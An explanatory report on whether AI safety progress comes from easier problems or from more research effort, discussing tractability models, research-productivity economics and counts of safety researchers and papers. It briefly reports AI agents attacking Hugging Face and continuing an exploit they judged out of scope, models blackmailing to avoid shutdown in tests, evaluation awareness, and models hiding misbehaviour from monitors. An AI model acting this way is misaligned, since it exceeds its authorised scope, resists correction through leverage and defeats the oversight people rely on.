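# Is AI safety progress driven by easier problems or by more research?

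## What safety progress is, and two ways it can come about

AI safety is the field of research on preventing or reducing the harm that AI systems cause. Researchers disagree about how broad the field is. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) defends a broad definition that includes any project with this aim, including work on bias, misinformation and privacy. Many researchers and organisations define the field more narrowly, either as work on catastrophic risks from future systems or as a branch of safety engineering.

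There is a fair amount of agreement about what technical safety work consists of. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), which drew on more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, describes the purpose as making AI "more trustworthy rather than merely more powerful" and sorts the research into four areas. Risk assessment estimates how likely and how severe a harm would be, for example by testing whether a model can help with a cyberattack. Development covers specifying what a system should do, building it, and checking the result against the specification. Control means monitoring a system in use and intervening when necessary. Societal resilience prepares the rest of society for failures that the other work doesn't prevent, for instance by speeding up the repair of vulnerable software.

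Safety progress means getting better at making AI systems of a given capability behave as intended and resist misuse. The definition holds capability fixed because a model too weak to do any damage is harmless even if no one has learned how to make it safe.

### Alignment, capability, effort and tractability

Capability is what an AI model can do, whether or not it does it safely. Alignment is the degree to which a model pursues what its developers and users intend. A locksmith's capability, for example, is the range of locks he can open. He is aligned to the extent that he opens only the doors whose owners have called him, and does so in a way they would accept. If he gets a customer back into her flat by smashing the window, he is capable but misaligned on that job.

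*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) similarly defines alignment as a model's propensity to use its capabilities in line with human intentions, values or norms. A model can therefore be capable without being aligned. In 2026, for example, a group of OpenAI's AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision) attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Breaking in took capability, and the agents were misaligned because they used it this way. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) quotes one agent's written reasoning, in which it noted that the exploit was outside the intended scope, that the task was otherwise impossible and that other agents were doing it, and concluded that it should continue.

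Großmann is sceptical of the whole concept of alignment, and one of his objections applies to measuring progress. An aligned system can cause harm by accident, and a misaligned one may happen to cause none, so outcomes alone do not show whether a system is aligned. Unless somebody fixes the target in advance, almost any harm can later be called "unintended". A claim that models have become better aligned therefore needs a stated target, and different targets, such as a user's instructions or society's values, can give different answers.

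Research effort is the work that goes into safety research, whether measured in person-years, money, computing power or AI labour. Six people who dig a well for two months put in one person-year of effort, whether or not they reach water. The difficulty of a problem is the total research effort it takes to solve, which for the well is all the digging needed to reach water. Tractability is how much safety progress one more unit of research effort brings. For the well, it is how much deeper the shaft gets if a seventh digger joins for a month, which may be a metre in loose soil or nothing in a narrow shaft already crowded with six people.

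The term comes from attempts to decide which of the world's problems deserve more money and labour, and there it has a slightly different definition. EA Forum's *ITN framework* traces the approach to Holden Karnofsky's work for the charity evaluator GiveWell around 2013, and the formula to Owen Cotton-Barratt in 2014. Cotton-Barratt defined tractability as the percentage of a problem solved per *percentage* increase in resources, and neglectedness as the percentage increase in resources that one extra person or dollar amounts to. If one multiplies the two, the middle term cancels:

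(% of problem solved ÷ % increase in resources) × (% increase in resources ÷ extra person) = % of problem solved ÷ extra person

The right-hand side is the quantity in the well example, which *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* calls absolute tractability. The distinction matters in a growing field. Suppose that 1% more resources always solves another 0.1% of some problem. One newcomer supplies that 1% in a field of 100 people, but it takes ten in a field of 1,000, so each of them contributes a tenth as much, although the problem is the same. Some problems don't behave this way. The same essay gives the example of a pile of trash in a backyard, where the cost of removal is roughly proportional to the amount removed.

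### Three things that "easier" can mean

People who say that AI safety is "getting easier" can mean several things, which parallel the reasons a crew might dig three metres in a week when they had planned to dig one. The ground may have been soft all along, and the survey wrong. It may have rained, or a neighbour may have lent them a drill. Or they may have dug only through the topsoil, with granite starting at three metres.

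The problem may always have been easier than feared, because nobody knew at the outset how hard it was. An earlier essay, *Success without dignity*, called it plausible that aligning roughly human-level AI would be "easy, trivial or nonexistent", and also plausible that it would be fiendishly hard. With a range that wide, a good result can mostly be evidence of how hard the problem is. The researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso reads several results this way. Garriga-Alonso's *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?* describes an experiment in which Cundy and Gleave built a lie detector that reads a model's internal activity, then trained the model to avoid setting it off. The rate of lying fell from 25% to 5%, and the detector kept working throughout without being updated, despite the worry that the model would learn to fool it. However, the experiment covered only one detector in one kind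 of scenario, and Großmann cites other work in which training against a monitor of a model's written reasoning can lead the model to conceal its misbehaviour.

Outside changes, by contrast, alter the problem itself. The standard example is training on human text. In 2019 prominent AI researchers were debating whether anyone could get an AI to understand human values. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* recounts that the leading method at the time was trial and error in simulated worlds. AlphaGo Zero mastered Go by playing millions of games against itself, and it was hard to see where human values would enter such a process. Then developers turned to training language models on vast quantities of human writing, and the models picked up notions such as "helpful" and "harmless". Safety researchers could build on those notions instead of instilling them from nothing. Gradual progress also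 helped, because developers released many models in succession, which let researchers study real systems and correct mistakes from one model to the next.

Better tools belong here too. Leike (2026) writes in *Alignment is not solved* that Claude Code, a programming assistant from the AI company Anthropic, now produces almost all the research code for his alignment team there. In an informal poll, Anthropic's alignment managers said they would give up 10–25% of their staff to keep their AI assistants. The gain from these assistants counts as higher tractability if research effort includes only people, but part of it counts as more effort if AI labour is included.

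Outside changes can also make the problem harder. Bengio and colleagues report that models more often distinguish a test from real use (evaluation awareness), which has made reliable testing before release more difficult. In several test scenarios, AI models also resorted to blackmail to avoid being shut down. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) traces this behaviour in the company's own models to patterns that came from the initial training on human text and that later training did not suppress enough.

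The remaining possibility is that researchers have so far met only the easy part of the problem. Leike, who is optimistic overall, wrote in January 2026 that the field is still doing alignment "on easy mode". People can read and judge what current models produce, and they rely on this to make training data, review transcripts and evaluate progress. Once models do things that people cannot follow, many of these methods will no longer work as they do now. Models are getting closer to that point. By April 2026 Anthropic had a model, Claude Mythos Preview, that it described as significantly more capable than any before it.

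There are already some signs of what comes after it. Anthropic spent a good part of 2025 on scalable oversight (methods for supervising AI on tasks that people cannot easily check) for difficult tasks without a clear right answer. According to Leike, it made little progress and doesn't really know why. In *Alignment remains a hard unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger, who also works on alignment at Anthropic, considers the misbehaviour that researchers have found so far to be the easy version, because anyone who looks at it can see that it is misbehaviour.

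Of the three, only an outside change alters the difficulty of the problem. Discovering that the problem was always easier than feared corrects an estimate, and finishing the easy parts first does neither. The three also have very different implications for the remaining work. If the original fears were exaggerated across the board, the rest may turn out to be easier too. If outside changes made the problem easier, further progress depends heavily on whether those changes last, for example on whether models keep reasoning in text that people can read. If only the easy part is finished, progress could stop suddenly even after a run of good results.

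### Why safety can improve while risk rises

AI safety can progress without risk falling. Bengio and colleagues define risk as the combination of the probability and severity of a harm. Both depend on how capable AI systems are and how people use them, as well as on how well those systems behave.

A model can do harm less often per task than its predecessor and still do more harm in total. Suppose one model does something harmful in one task out of 1,000, and its users give it a million tasks a year. That makes 1,000 harmful acts a year. Its successor does harm in only one task out of 10,000, but it is so useful that people give it 100 million tasks a year, which makes 10,000 harmful acts. If the successor is also more skilled, each act may do more damage.

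Anthropic found itself in roughly this position in April 2026. Its risk report on Mythos Preview calls the model the best-aligned that the company had released to that date, and still puts the overall risk at "very low, but higher than for previous models". The report breaks the risk into two steps: a model must attempt a harmful action, and the attempt must succeed. Alignment bears on the attempt. Success depends on monitoring and security, and a model that is very good at software engineering and at finding security holes is also better at getting around restrictions. Anthropic had improved its monitoring in the meantime, and staff were giving the model more work to do on its own. The company concluded that it would have to speed up its work on safeguards just to keep risks low. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control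 Risk* reproduces the company's own comparison with a mountain guide: a careful, seasoned guide may put clients in more danger than a careless novice, because people follow the seasoned guide up harder mountains. (Nor does alignment improve with every release. Anthropic later placed Mythos 5 slightly behind Mythos Preview in its alignment tests.)

This is one company's assessment of its own product, but the same pattern appears in wider surveys of the field. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), an essay that labels its content as intuitions, says that more capable models have also been better aligned, but that alignment hasn't improved enough to match the higher stakes.

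Risk can also fall without any safety progress, because people start using methods that already exist. Casper and Mindermann note that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents. They judge the science on AI-generated child sexual abuse material to be comparatively mature, and see standards, adoption and safeguards that users cannot remove as the main constraint. Incident counts are therefore a poor measure of progress in safety research.

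### One improvement, two explanations

One case from Leike's account shows how this report's question arises. Earlier Claude models were prone to agentic misalignment, meaning harmful actions taken while working as an agent, such as the blackmail described above. Anthropic added some example data, training prompts and artificial data for scoring behaviour. The measured rate fell to essentially zero with Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, and according to Leike it was still essentially zero in January 2026.

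On one reading, research effort stopped the blackmail. People noticed the problem, built tests for it and made the training material, and without that work the blackmail would have continued. On the other reading, the problem may have been easy, or years of training on human text may have made it easy, since a few modest additions seem to have been enough to remove the behaviour. Leike himself calls the interventions simple and credits one colleague with most of the work. To tell these readings apart, we would want at least a Sonnet 4.5 trained without the new material and some idea of what a second or third colleague would have added.

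The two mechanisms are competing explanations because safety progress is, by definition, research effort multiplied by research productivity (the progress made per unit of effort). If progress doubles, effort could have doubled, productivity could have doubled, or both could have risen by less. Formal models refine this definition, but the ambiguity remains in all of them.

The answer affects where people should give money and what careers they should choose. If research effort drives progress, more researchers will bring more of it, and Casper and Mindermann are right to call for faster public and private investment. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research takes this side, writing that risk is "very elastic to how much people try". If progress comes from easier problems, an additional researcher may add little and could do more good elsewhere. Garriga-Alonso draws this conclusion because he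 believes the present tools will probably suffice. He lists other causes that deserve the attention, including factory farming, the welfare of digital minds and the danger that one person gains permanent power over everyone else.

In an exchange with Hubinger, he credits Anthropic's researchers with much of the progress and says that if everyone quit, "we'd be in terrible shape". But he doubts the value of additional people. A field can owe nearly all its progress to its current researchers and still gain little from the next one, so evidence that research effort has mattered so far is not yet evidence that more of it will help.

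Hubinger agrees that the current level of investment is working for current models, but he expects the problem to become substantially harder. If he is right, the field would have no reason to send researchers away just because the problem has been easy so far. It would need them to work on supervising systems more capable than their supervisors, where effort has so far produced the least progress.

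## Models of how effort and difficulty produce progress

Safety progress equals research effort times research productivity by definition, which makes the equation an accounting identity. In logarithms the multiplication becomes an addition, so the growth rates add up:

growth of safety progress = growth of research effort + growth of research productivity

If a field makes 10% more progress this year than last year and puts in 7% more effort, its productivity (progress per unit of effort) must have grown by about 3%. These figures don't show why it grew. Researchers may have had better tools, or they may have moved on to easier problems.

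### Ideas that get harder to find

Economists use the same identity to study technology. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) applied it to industries, products and individual firms, and found that research effort was rising substantially while research productivity was falling sharply. The best-known case in the paper is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. That growth has stayed at about 35% a year, but sustaining it today takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, so each researcher's contribution must have shrunk by the same factor.

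The number of "researchers" here is total spending on research and development divided by scientists' wages, as the OECD explains, so money spent on equipment counts as if it had paid for people. In AI safety, where computing power can be a large expense, this number could differ a lot from a head count.

Transistor counts doubled steadily even as chips became harder to improve, so the doubling alone doesn't show how difficulty changed. AI models could likewise become safer at a steady rate while the remaining problems got much harder, as long as research effort grew fast enough to make up for it.

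Relihan's *New ideas are getting harder to find* reports similar results for crop yields and new drugs. One explanation, from study co-author John Van Reenen, is that researchers need longer training to reach the frontier as knowledge accumulates. Cancer research was a partial exception, because its productivity rose from 1975 to the mid-1980s before it fell. A young field's problems may therefore get easier for a while.

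Not everyone accepts that research productivity is falling. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (2026) gives several objections, including that ideas are becoming cheaper to produce and that the measurements are flawed. It also lists at least five measures of research productivity, which do not rise and fall together.

### The Jones equation

To go beyond the identity, one has to say what productivity depends on. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995:

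growth rate of A = θ × I^λ × A^(−β)

A is the level of technology and I is the research effort going in at the moment. The other three letters are constants:

- θ (theta) is how productive research is in general.
- λ (lambda) is how much faster research goes when more people do it at once. If λ is 1, twice the staff work twice as fast. If λ is 0.5, it takes four times the staff to double the speed, because people duplicate each other's work or wait for each other.
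- β (beta) is how much past progress slows further progress. If β is 1, the growth rate halves whenever A doubles, unless effort rises.

In the long run, A grows λ/β times as fast as effort. With λ = 0.5 and β = 1, if effort grows by 20% a year, technology eventually grows by about 10% a year. If effort stops growing, technological growth gradually fades.

The different meanings of "easier" enter this equation differently. Training on human text raised θ for alignment research. A field that has solved its easy problems has a higher A, and β determines how much that slows it down. If alignment was always easier than people feared, θ never changed and people had underestimated it.

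The two factors in the accounting identity are also not independent in this equation, because adding researchers lowers the productivity of each one when λ is below 1. Erdil and colleagues cite two meta-analyses (studies that pool earlier estimates) on these constants. One found that past ideas slow new ones only weakly, and the other found fairly strong diminishing returns to adding research effort at once.

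Forecasters now apply the equation to research done by AI. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses it to estimate how much technological progress a rapidly growing AI workforce could produce in a decade. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) says ideas are probably getting harder to find in AI research too, but argues that hundreds of thousands of AI research assistants could more than make up for this.

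Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, builds a related model for AI safety. An AI company divides its computing power among customers, capability research and safety research, and its safety knowledge S grows at the rate

growth of S per month = a × σ(F) × y(s)

Here s is the share of computing power that goes to safety research, and y(s) is how fast the company learns with that share. σ(F) describes how research opportunities change with the capability F of the company's best model. The remaining factor, a, is the general productivity of safety research. Every time S rises by 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2), the monthly probability of a catastrophe at a given capability halves.

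Nobody has measured a in these units, as Gan points out, and the results depend heavily on it. In one scenario, the most capable model would exceed a fixed risk limit by a factor of about 57 if the company did no safety research. Getting under the limit takes 5.8 halvings, or about 17 months at 2.9 months per halving if all computing power goes to safety. The company has 30 months for everything, including capability research. If safety research is only half as productive as the scenario assumes, no policy can meet both the risk limit and the deadline. The assumed productivity is an informed guess based on the judgments of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting organisation.

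### One problem of unknown difficulty

In Gan's model, every month of research brings some protection. Other problems bring no benefit until someone solves them, and nobody knows beforehand how much work that will take. Cotton-Barratt models these problems in the Global Priorities Project's *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty*. His examples include building an economical fusion reactor and writing down a concrete description of human values.

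He gives each problem a threshold D, which is its difficulty. Once people have put in D units of effort, they have solved the problem completely, and until then they have nothing. Since nobody knows D, he assumes only that it lies between x, the least effort that could plausibly be enough, and y, the most that the problem could plausibly take. Within this range, he treats every order of magnitude as equally likely, so that D is as likely to lie between 1,000 and 10,000 as between 10,000 and 100,000. Statisticians call this a log-uniform prior. The chance of success by the time total effort reaches z is then

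log(z/x) ÷ log(y/x)

Suppose a problem could take anywhere from 1,000 to 1,000,000 person-years to solve, with a one-in-three chance that the true figure lies in each factor of ten. Researchers have spent 10,000 person-years without success, so the true figure must be higher than that, which leaves two factors of ten. If they double the total to 20,000, their chance of solving the problem along the way is log 2 ÷ log 100, or about 15%.

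If researchers reach 100,000 person-years without a solution, only one factor of ten is left, and the next doubling has a 30% chance of success. But that doubling takes 100,000 person-years, whereas the earlier one required 10,000. One extra person-year has roughly a 1 in 46,000 chance of producing the solution at the 10,000 mark, and 1 in 230,000 at the 100,000 mark. Tractability has fallen by a factor of five, although the problem's difficulty has not changed.

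In the formula, only the ratio of z to x and y matters, so making the problem ten times easier does as much good as multiplying total effort by ten. Suppose a new tool divides the difficulty by ten just after the researchers have spent their 10,000 person-years, and their old work still counts in full. There is then a 50% chance that they have already done enough. Without the tool, they would have to reach 100,000 person-years for the same chance. If total effort grows by 21% a year, which is one estimate of the field's recent growth, reaching that total would take about 12 years.

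So if the switch to training on human text made alignment ten times easier, it helped as much as 12 years of growth in the field. Evaluation awareness would cancel that gain if it made the problem ten times harder.

One limit of the model is that researchers may already know something about how much work a task needs. If the task includes a routine part that takes 1,000 person-years, the total can't be less than that, and if a slow but certain method takes 100,000, the total needed can't be more. The model also assumes that researchers can recognise a solution when they have one, which evaluation awareness makes harder in AI safety.

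The problem may also be impossible. Cotton-Barratt advised a commenter to multiply the value of the work by the probability that a solution exists. That probability falls as failures accumulate. Suppose the researchers in the example initially thought there was a 50% chance that a solution existed. After 10,000 person-years without success, they should put it at 40%, and the next doubling of effort has only a 6% chance of succeeding.

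### A field of many problems

AI safety is a collection of problems, and Cotton-Barratt extended his argument to whole fields. A field might have forty problems, of which ten take 1 person-year each, ten take 10, ten take 100 and ten take 1,000. Researchers who start with the easiest would spend 10 person-years on the first ten problems, 100 on the next ten, 1,000 on the next ten and 10,000 on the last ten. Each batch takes ten times as much work as the one before, but brings the same benefit if the hard problems are no more valuable than the easy ones.

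Over the whole range, each doubling of total effort therefore produces the same amount of progress. Cotton-Barratt calls this pattern the "law of logarithmic returns". For a single problem, the logarithm describes only the progress people should expect beforehand, because actual progress comes all at once when the problem is solved. In a field with many problems, these jumps average out, so actual progress should follow the curve.

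The argument requires that the problems differ from one another and that their difficulties be spread fairly evenly over several orders of magnitude. It also requires that difficult problems not be systematically more or less valuable than easy ones, and that no single problem be far more valuable than all the others.

The order in which researchers tackle the problems matters less than one might think. Cotton-Barratt used a spreadsheet to model an extreme case in which people know nothing about the problems and work equally on all 100, each 5% harder than the one before. An extra unit of effort achieved about a quarter as much after 1,000 units as after 200, compared with a fifth under logarithmic returns. The gap grew later, when few problems were left, but Cotton-Barratt suspects this growth is an artefact because researchers in real fields usually find new questions as they go.

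If a field has logarithmic returns and its effort grows exponentially, its progress is linear over time. At 21% annual growth, total effort doubles about every 3.6 years, so the field should make the same amount of progress in each 3.6-year period. Faster progress would suggest that something other than effort is contributing.

There is some evidence for this pattern in other fields. Cotton-Barratt cites the philosopher Nicholas Rescher, who observed in 1978 that first-rate scientific discoveries arrived at a steady rate while resources grew exponentially. The number of new drugs approved in the United States has also risen roughly linearly despite exponentially growing budgets, although there may be other reasons for that. Young fields may do better. Roland Wagner-Döbler compared the number of first-rate contributors with the total number, and found a logarithmic relationship in mature fields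 but a square-root relationship in new ones. If AI safety still counts as a new field, four times as many researchers might bring twice as many first-rate ones. But it's unclear how well the number of first-rate contributors measures progress.

Exponentially growing effort produces linear progress in Cotton-Barratt's model and exponential progress in the Jones equation, but this disagreement may only be about scale. Suppose the rate of harmful acts halves every time total research effort doubles. Progress is then exponential if measured in tasks completed per harmful act (1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 8,000), but linear if measured in halvings (0, 1, 2, 3). According to Erdil and colleagues, it is often unclear which scale is right for the equation. A claim that safety progress is "accelerating" therefore means little without a stated scale.

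The law fails when one problem is worth much more than the rest. If the hard part of alignment is supervising systems whose work people cannot follow, as Leike and Hubinger suspect, researchers could solve dozens of smaller problems at the rate the law predicts and still miss most of the benefit. If that problem turns out to be impossible, more effort on it won't help.

It also fails when work has to be done in sequence. A thousand person-years can mean fifty people for twenty years or a thousand people for one. If the research has ten stages that take a year each, and each stage depends on the one before, even a thousand people will need ten years, and doubling the staff won't shorten that.

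### How much tractability can vary

Thomas Kwa uses logarithmic returns to argue that most problems fall within a hundredfold range of tractability, which is narrower than people tend to assume. *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* defines tractability as the expected share of a problem that doubling the resources would solve, and takes 10% as a baseline. A problem ten times less tractable would need ten doublings, or about 1,000 times the resources, to get the same 10%. Kwa thinks most problems that are solvable in theory are more tractable than this. For example, with 1,000 times the resources, humanity would have a much better than 10% chance of starting a colony on Mars or solving the Riemann hypothesis, an open problem in mathematics. A problem ten times more tractable than the baseline would be completely solved after one doubling, and such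 opportunities are rare.

Kwa's range is still very wide for AI safety. If total effort doubles every 3.6 years and each doubling solves 10% of the problem, solving all of it takes 36 years. At the top of the range, where each doubling solves 100%, it takes 3.6 years. At the bottom, where each doubling solves 1%, it takes 360 years, and the field would run out of people long before then.

Kwa allows for exceptions, including problems that are impossible and problems that nobody knows how to attack. The mathematician Richard Hamming said that he and his colleagues at Bell Labs never worked on time travel or teleportation because they had no way to attack either problem, although success would have guaranteed a Nobel Prize. One commenter asked whether AI alignment might be similar, since the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the field's more pessimistic organisations, had said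 it saw no promising way to attack the core problem.

Another commenter objected that logarithmic returns are essentially an "ignorance prior", an assumption for when one knows nothing about a problem's structure. When COVID-19 emerged, going from $1 million to $2 million clearly would not get a vaccine to billions of people, but going from $100 billion to $200 billion might. A third commenter pointed out that people tend to redefine problems so that they always seem mostly unsolved. Few would say that the world has solved more than 90% of undernourishment, although fewer than 10% of people are undernourished. Someone estimating what share of AI safety problems has been solved could easily make the same mistake, because every new capability adds more problems.

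### Why the timing of work matters

In the models of Cotton-Barratt and Kwa, a person-year counts the same whenever somebody works it. The philosopher Toby Ord disagrees. Ord (2014), in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, argues that the date of a piece of work can plausibly change its value tenfold in either direction. (Existential risks are those that threaten humanity's survival or its long-term potential.)

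The reason to wait is what Ord calls nearsightedness. The further away a danger is, the harder it is to see what would help against it. Someone who spends ten years making self-improving AI safer may find that the real danger was in another part of AI, or that ordinary AI researchers would have done the same work anyway. Later researchers may also have better tools. Ord thinks that specific research done early could be worth less than a tenth of the same research done later.

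Other kinds of work are more valuable when done early. People should find out that a field is heading in the wrong direction before they train hundreds of others for the wrong job (course setting). Skills are more useful to researchers with long careers ahead of them (self-improvement). An hour of early recruiting might lead to a hundred hours of work by other people (growth). Researchers also have to start early if their work has many stages that must follow one another (serial depth). Ord was least certain about serial depth, because the business examples he knew of involved delays of only a couple of years.

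In 2014 he concluded that people worried about existential risk should spend the next decade mainly on direction, skills and growth, and leave most of the specific research for later. He relied on a survey in which the median expert gave even odds of roughly human-level AI by 2040, and there is less reason to wait if less time is available. One reader replied that concrete research teaches people things that planning doesn't, and that it attracts people who want to do research rather than people who like to talk about it. When the EA Forum featured the essay again in January 2026, a few readers commented on how the decade had gone. They leaned towards thinking the community should have invested more in growth, but they were far too few to settle the matter.

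Gan finds a similar trade-off over a much shorter period. Safety research may be more productive if a company does it late in developing a powerful AI system, but the earlier models then go without its protection.

Timing makes it harder to compare effort with progress year by year. Researchers today can experiment on language models that did not exist in 2014, so they would get more done per person even if they were no more talented than researchers were then. Recruiting and training produce safety progress only in later years, when it appears to be entirely the work of later researchers.

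### Telling the two mechanisms apart

Plotting research effort and safety over time reveals little about whether the research caused the progress. Suppose that total research effort doubles every 3.6 years and the rate of harmful acts halves every 3.6 years. Each doubling of effort may halve the rate, or the rate may halve on its own because newer models understand people better, with the research making no difference. Both explanations fit the data equally well. When effort grows at a steady percentage rate, its logarithm rises in a straight line, and so does anything else that improves steadily with time, such as the logarithm of computing power.

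Economists have run into the same difficulty. Erdil and colleagues propose that any measure of research effort should, at minimum, explain progress better than the assumption that effort has no effect (λ = 0). Often none of the available measures passes this test. This means that the data are too weak to show the effect of research, not that research is useless.

The effect of research effort on progress is hard to measure, partly because other things contribute too, such as research in neighbouring fields or more computing power for experiments. Also, nobody knows exactly whose work to count. For chess programs, one could count only the people who work on the leading ones, or everyone in the world who works on game-playing programs. The narrow count starts from a smaller number and can grow much faster. In AI safety, it is unclear whether to count engineers who make a model follow instructions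 because customers want it to. Bloom and colleagues considered studying the falling price of light, but gave up because they couldn't add up the research behind generators, compact fluorescent bulbs and LEDs, which had all contributed.

To separate the explanations, one needs cases in which effort and time do not move together, such as a developer that does almost no safety work or a problem that suddenly attracts a lot of it. In such cases the explanations predict different results:

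| What to look at | An outside change made the problem easier | The problem was always easier than feared | More research effort brought the progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety where people do little safety work | Improves anyway | Is good after very little work | Stays poor |
| Progress across problems and developers | Follows the outside change, whoever does the work | Depends little on effort beyond a small minimum | Is greatest where most effort went |
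| Effort needed for a given gain | Falls over time | Is low from the start and doesn't fall | Stays the same, or rises as the easy gains run out |

Even these comparisons can mislead. A developer with three safety researchers can make its models safer by copying published methods that others paid to develop. Developers may also put most of their staff on the problems that worry them most, so the problems with the most researchers could look the worst, just as hospitals with the most doctors tend to have the sickest patients.

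The effort needed for a given gain is ambiguous too. It can fall because earlier research produced better tools, in which case that earlier effort deserves part of the credit. It can also rise while outside changes are helping researchers. For example, chips became 18 times harder to improve over a period in which their designers got far better computers.

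## How fast the field has grown: people, papers and money

The estimate that AI safety research grows by about 21% a year comes from a head count, Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025). McAleese searched for organisations that work on AI safety with Google and an AI search tool, then used their websites to estimate how many people at each one do safety work. He counts in full-time equivalents (FTEs), where one FTE is one person working full-time or several people whose part-time work adds up to the same amount.

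By September 2025 he had found 67 active organisations doing technical research, with 604 FTEs between them. The largest were the UK's AI Security Institute (50 FTEs), Anthropic (40), METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models (31), Google DeepMind (30) and the research organisation Apart Research (30). Roughly 500 more FTEs worked on policy, governance and advocacy. In 2022 he had estimated 300 technical and 100 non-technical FTEs, so by his figures the whole field grew from 400 to 1,100 FTEs in three years, with technical FTEs about doubling and non-technical FTEs growing about fivefold.

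McAleese got the 21% growth rate by fitting an exponential curve to the number of technical FTEs in each year from 2010 to 2025. The number of technical organisations grew slightly faster, at 24% a year.

### How far to trust the head count

A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) objected that these figures cover only people at AI safety organisations, and so leave out many academics who work on safety more or less full-time without calling it that. He also found Chinese groups "notably missing", though the technical list has one, at Peking University. He thought CHAI had about 18 technical FTEs, not the 10 in the table.

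McAleese agreed that he was using staff at safety organisations as a proxy for the size of the field. Someone who splits their time between ordinary language model research and alignment, for example, would not appear in his count. He said he might add an "other" category for such people.

Other errors make the count too high. The non-technical table lists the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence with 25 FTEs, but a researcher there guessed that perhaps a quarter of its work was relevant to advanced AI. McAleese replied that he had guessed the relevant fraction for each organisation and may have guessed too high for some.

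The figures for AI companies are especially uncertain. The table gives Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI a combined 85 technical FTEs, but one reader believed Google DeepMind's safety team alone had more than 40 people. McAleese inferred the numbers from the companies' research agendas and publications, and counted only teams that work on safety full-time. He accepted that many other employees may work on it some of the time.

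The growth rate is also unreliable, because McAleese had no staff numbers for past years and assumed that every organisation has had its present staff since it was founded. His method therefore counts 30 safety researchers at Google DeepMind in 2010, the year the company started. The curve shows when today's organisations were founded, weighted by their size in 2025, and misses all hiring within them. The method gives about 50 people for 2015, but a reader who was in the field then remembered at most 30 doing this kind of research, and McAleese agreed that his figure was too high. Growth from 30 people in 2015 to 604 in 2025 would be 35% a year.

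The doubling since 2022 is also less certain than it sounds, because it comes from comparing two different lists. The 2025 list includes organisations that already existed in 2022 but were missing from the earlier one. In the 2025 table alone, the technical organisations active in 2022 have 386 FTEs, so the rise to 604 is 56%. That figure is probably too low, since it again leaves out hiring at existing organisations. Nobody has measured whether technical staff doubled in these three years, though they may well have.

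Past revisions suggest that the current total is too low. In 2022, McAleese counted fewer than 50 technical researchers for 2016. In 2025, he counted more than 100 for that same year, partly because he had found more organisations. One reader calculated that if the pattern continues, the true total for 2025 would be 50–100% higher than the current count, or 900 to 1,200 technical FTEs.

### Two counts of papers

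Counting papers includes researchers who don't work at safety organisations. Machine learning researchers publish most of their important work at conferences, which accept 20–30% of submissions. One count covers all 55,794 papers that three leading conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS) accepted from 2019 to 2026. A language model classified each paper, based on its title and abstract, as mainly about AI safety, reliability, ethics or something else. It classified 2,328 papers, or 4.2%, as safety.

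| Year | Papers on safety | All papers accepted | Safety as a share of all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 2,701 | 0.3% |
| 2020 | 26 | 3,669 | 0.7% |
| 2021 | 31 | 4,674 | 0.7% |
| 2022 | 48 | 4,998 | 1.0% |
| 2023 | 101 | 6,619 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 8,905 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 744 | 12,249 | 6.1% |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 999 | 11,979 | 8.3% |

*Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) argues that AI safety research neglects harm to Black people, and includes a separate count of safety papers among 69,290 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025. The number of safety papers rose from 34 in 2020 (0.5% of that year's papers) to 1,282 in 2025 (6.4%). As in the three-conference count, the steepest relative rise came between 2023 and 2024, when the number went from 160 to 580.

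The two totals for 2025 are 744 and 1,282, and most of the difference comes from the choice of conferences. Silva and Oduro added one general AI conference, three on language processing and three on ethics. The resulting ten conferences accepted about 65% more papers that year than the original three. The share of safety papers is almost the same in both counts.

This agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks, because both counts used language models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and sorted papers into nearly the same four categories. Silva and Oduro did check their results. After a first screening, they used a longer prompt to remove papers in which safety was only a side note, which left 2,182 of 3,172 papers. Decisions by a language model from another company matched theirs 98% of the time in the first step, but only 85% in the second.

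The number of safety papers counted depends much more on the definition of safety than on the choice of conferences. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) uses a broad definition that includes general robustness, meaning whether a system still works when its inputs are unusual or someone has tampered with them. When Silva and Oduro looked up 1,882 of these safety papers, only 27% counted as safety under the narrower definition. Another 31% counted as research on reliability, and 32% had no safety focus, though some of these used "safety" in a different technical sense. Two equally careful counts of safety papers can therefore differ by a factor of three or four.

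### What the papers are about

The same four subfields have the most safety papers in both narrow counts: interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), alignment training (training models to behave as intended), red-teaming (attacking a model to find out how it fails) and adversarial robustness (resistance to deliberate attacks).

| Subfield | Three conferences, 2019–2026 | Ten conferences, 2020–2025 (Silva and Oduro) |
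|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 657 | 761 |
| Alignment training | 457 | 398 |
| Adversarial robustness | 298 | 127 |
| Red-teaming | 286 | 422 |
| Safeguards | 199 | 124 |
| Scalable oversight | 164 | 113 |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | 55 | 11 |
| Monitoring | 53 | 18 |
| Scheming and deception | 34 | 14 |
| Agent foundations (mathematical theory of goal-directed systems) | 27 | 37 |
| Control (limiting the damage a misaligned model can do) | 9 | 2 |
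| Biological risk | 3 | 1 |

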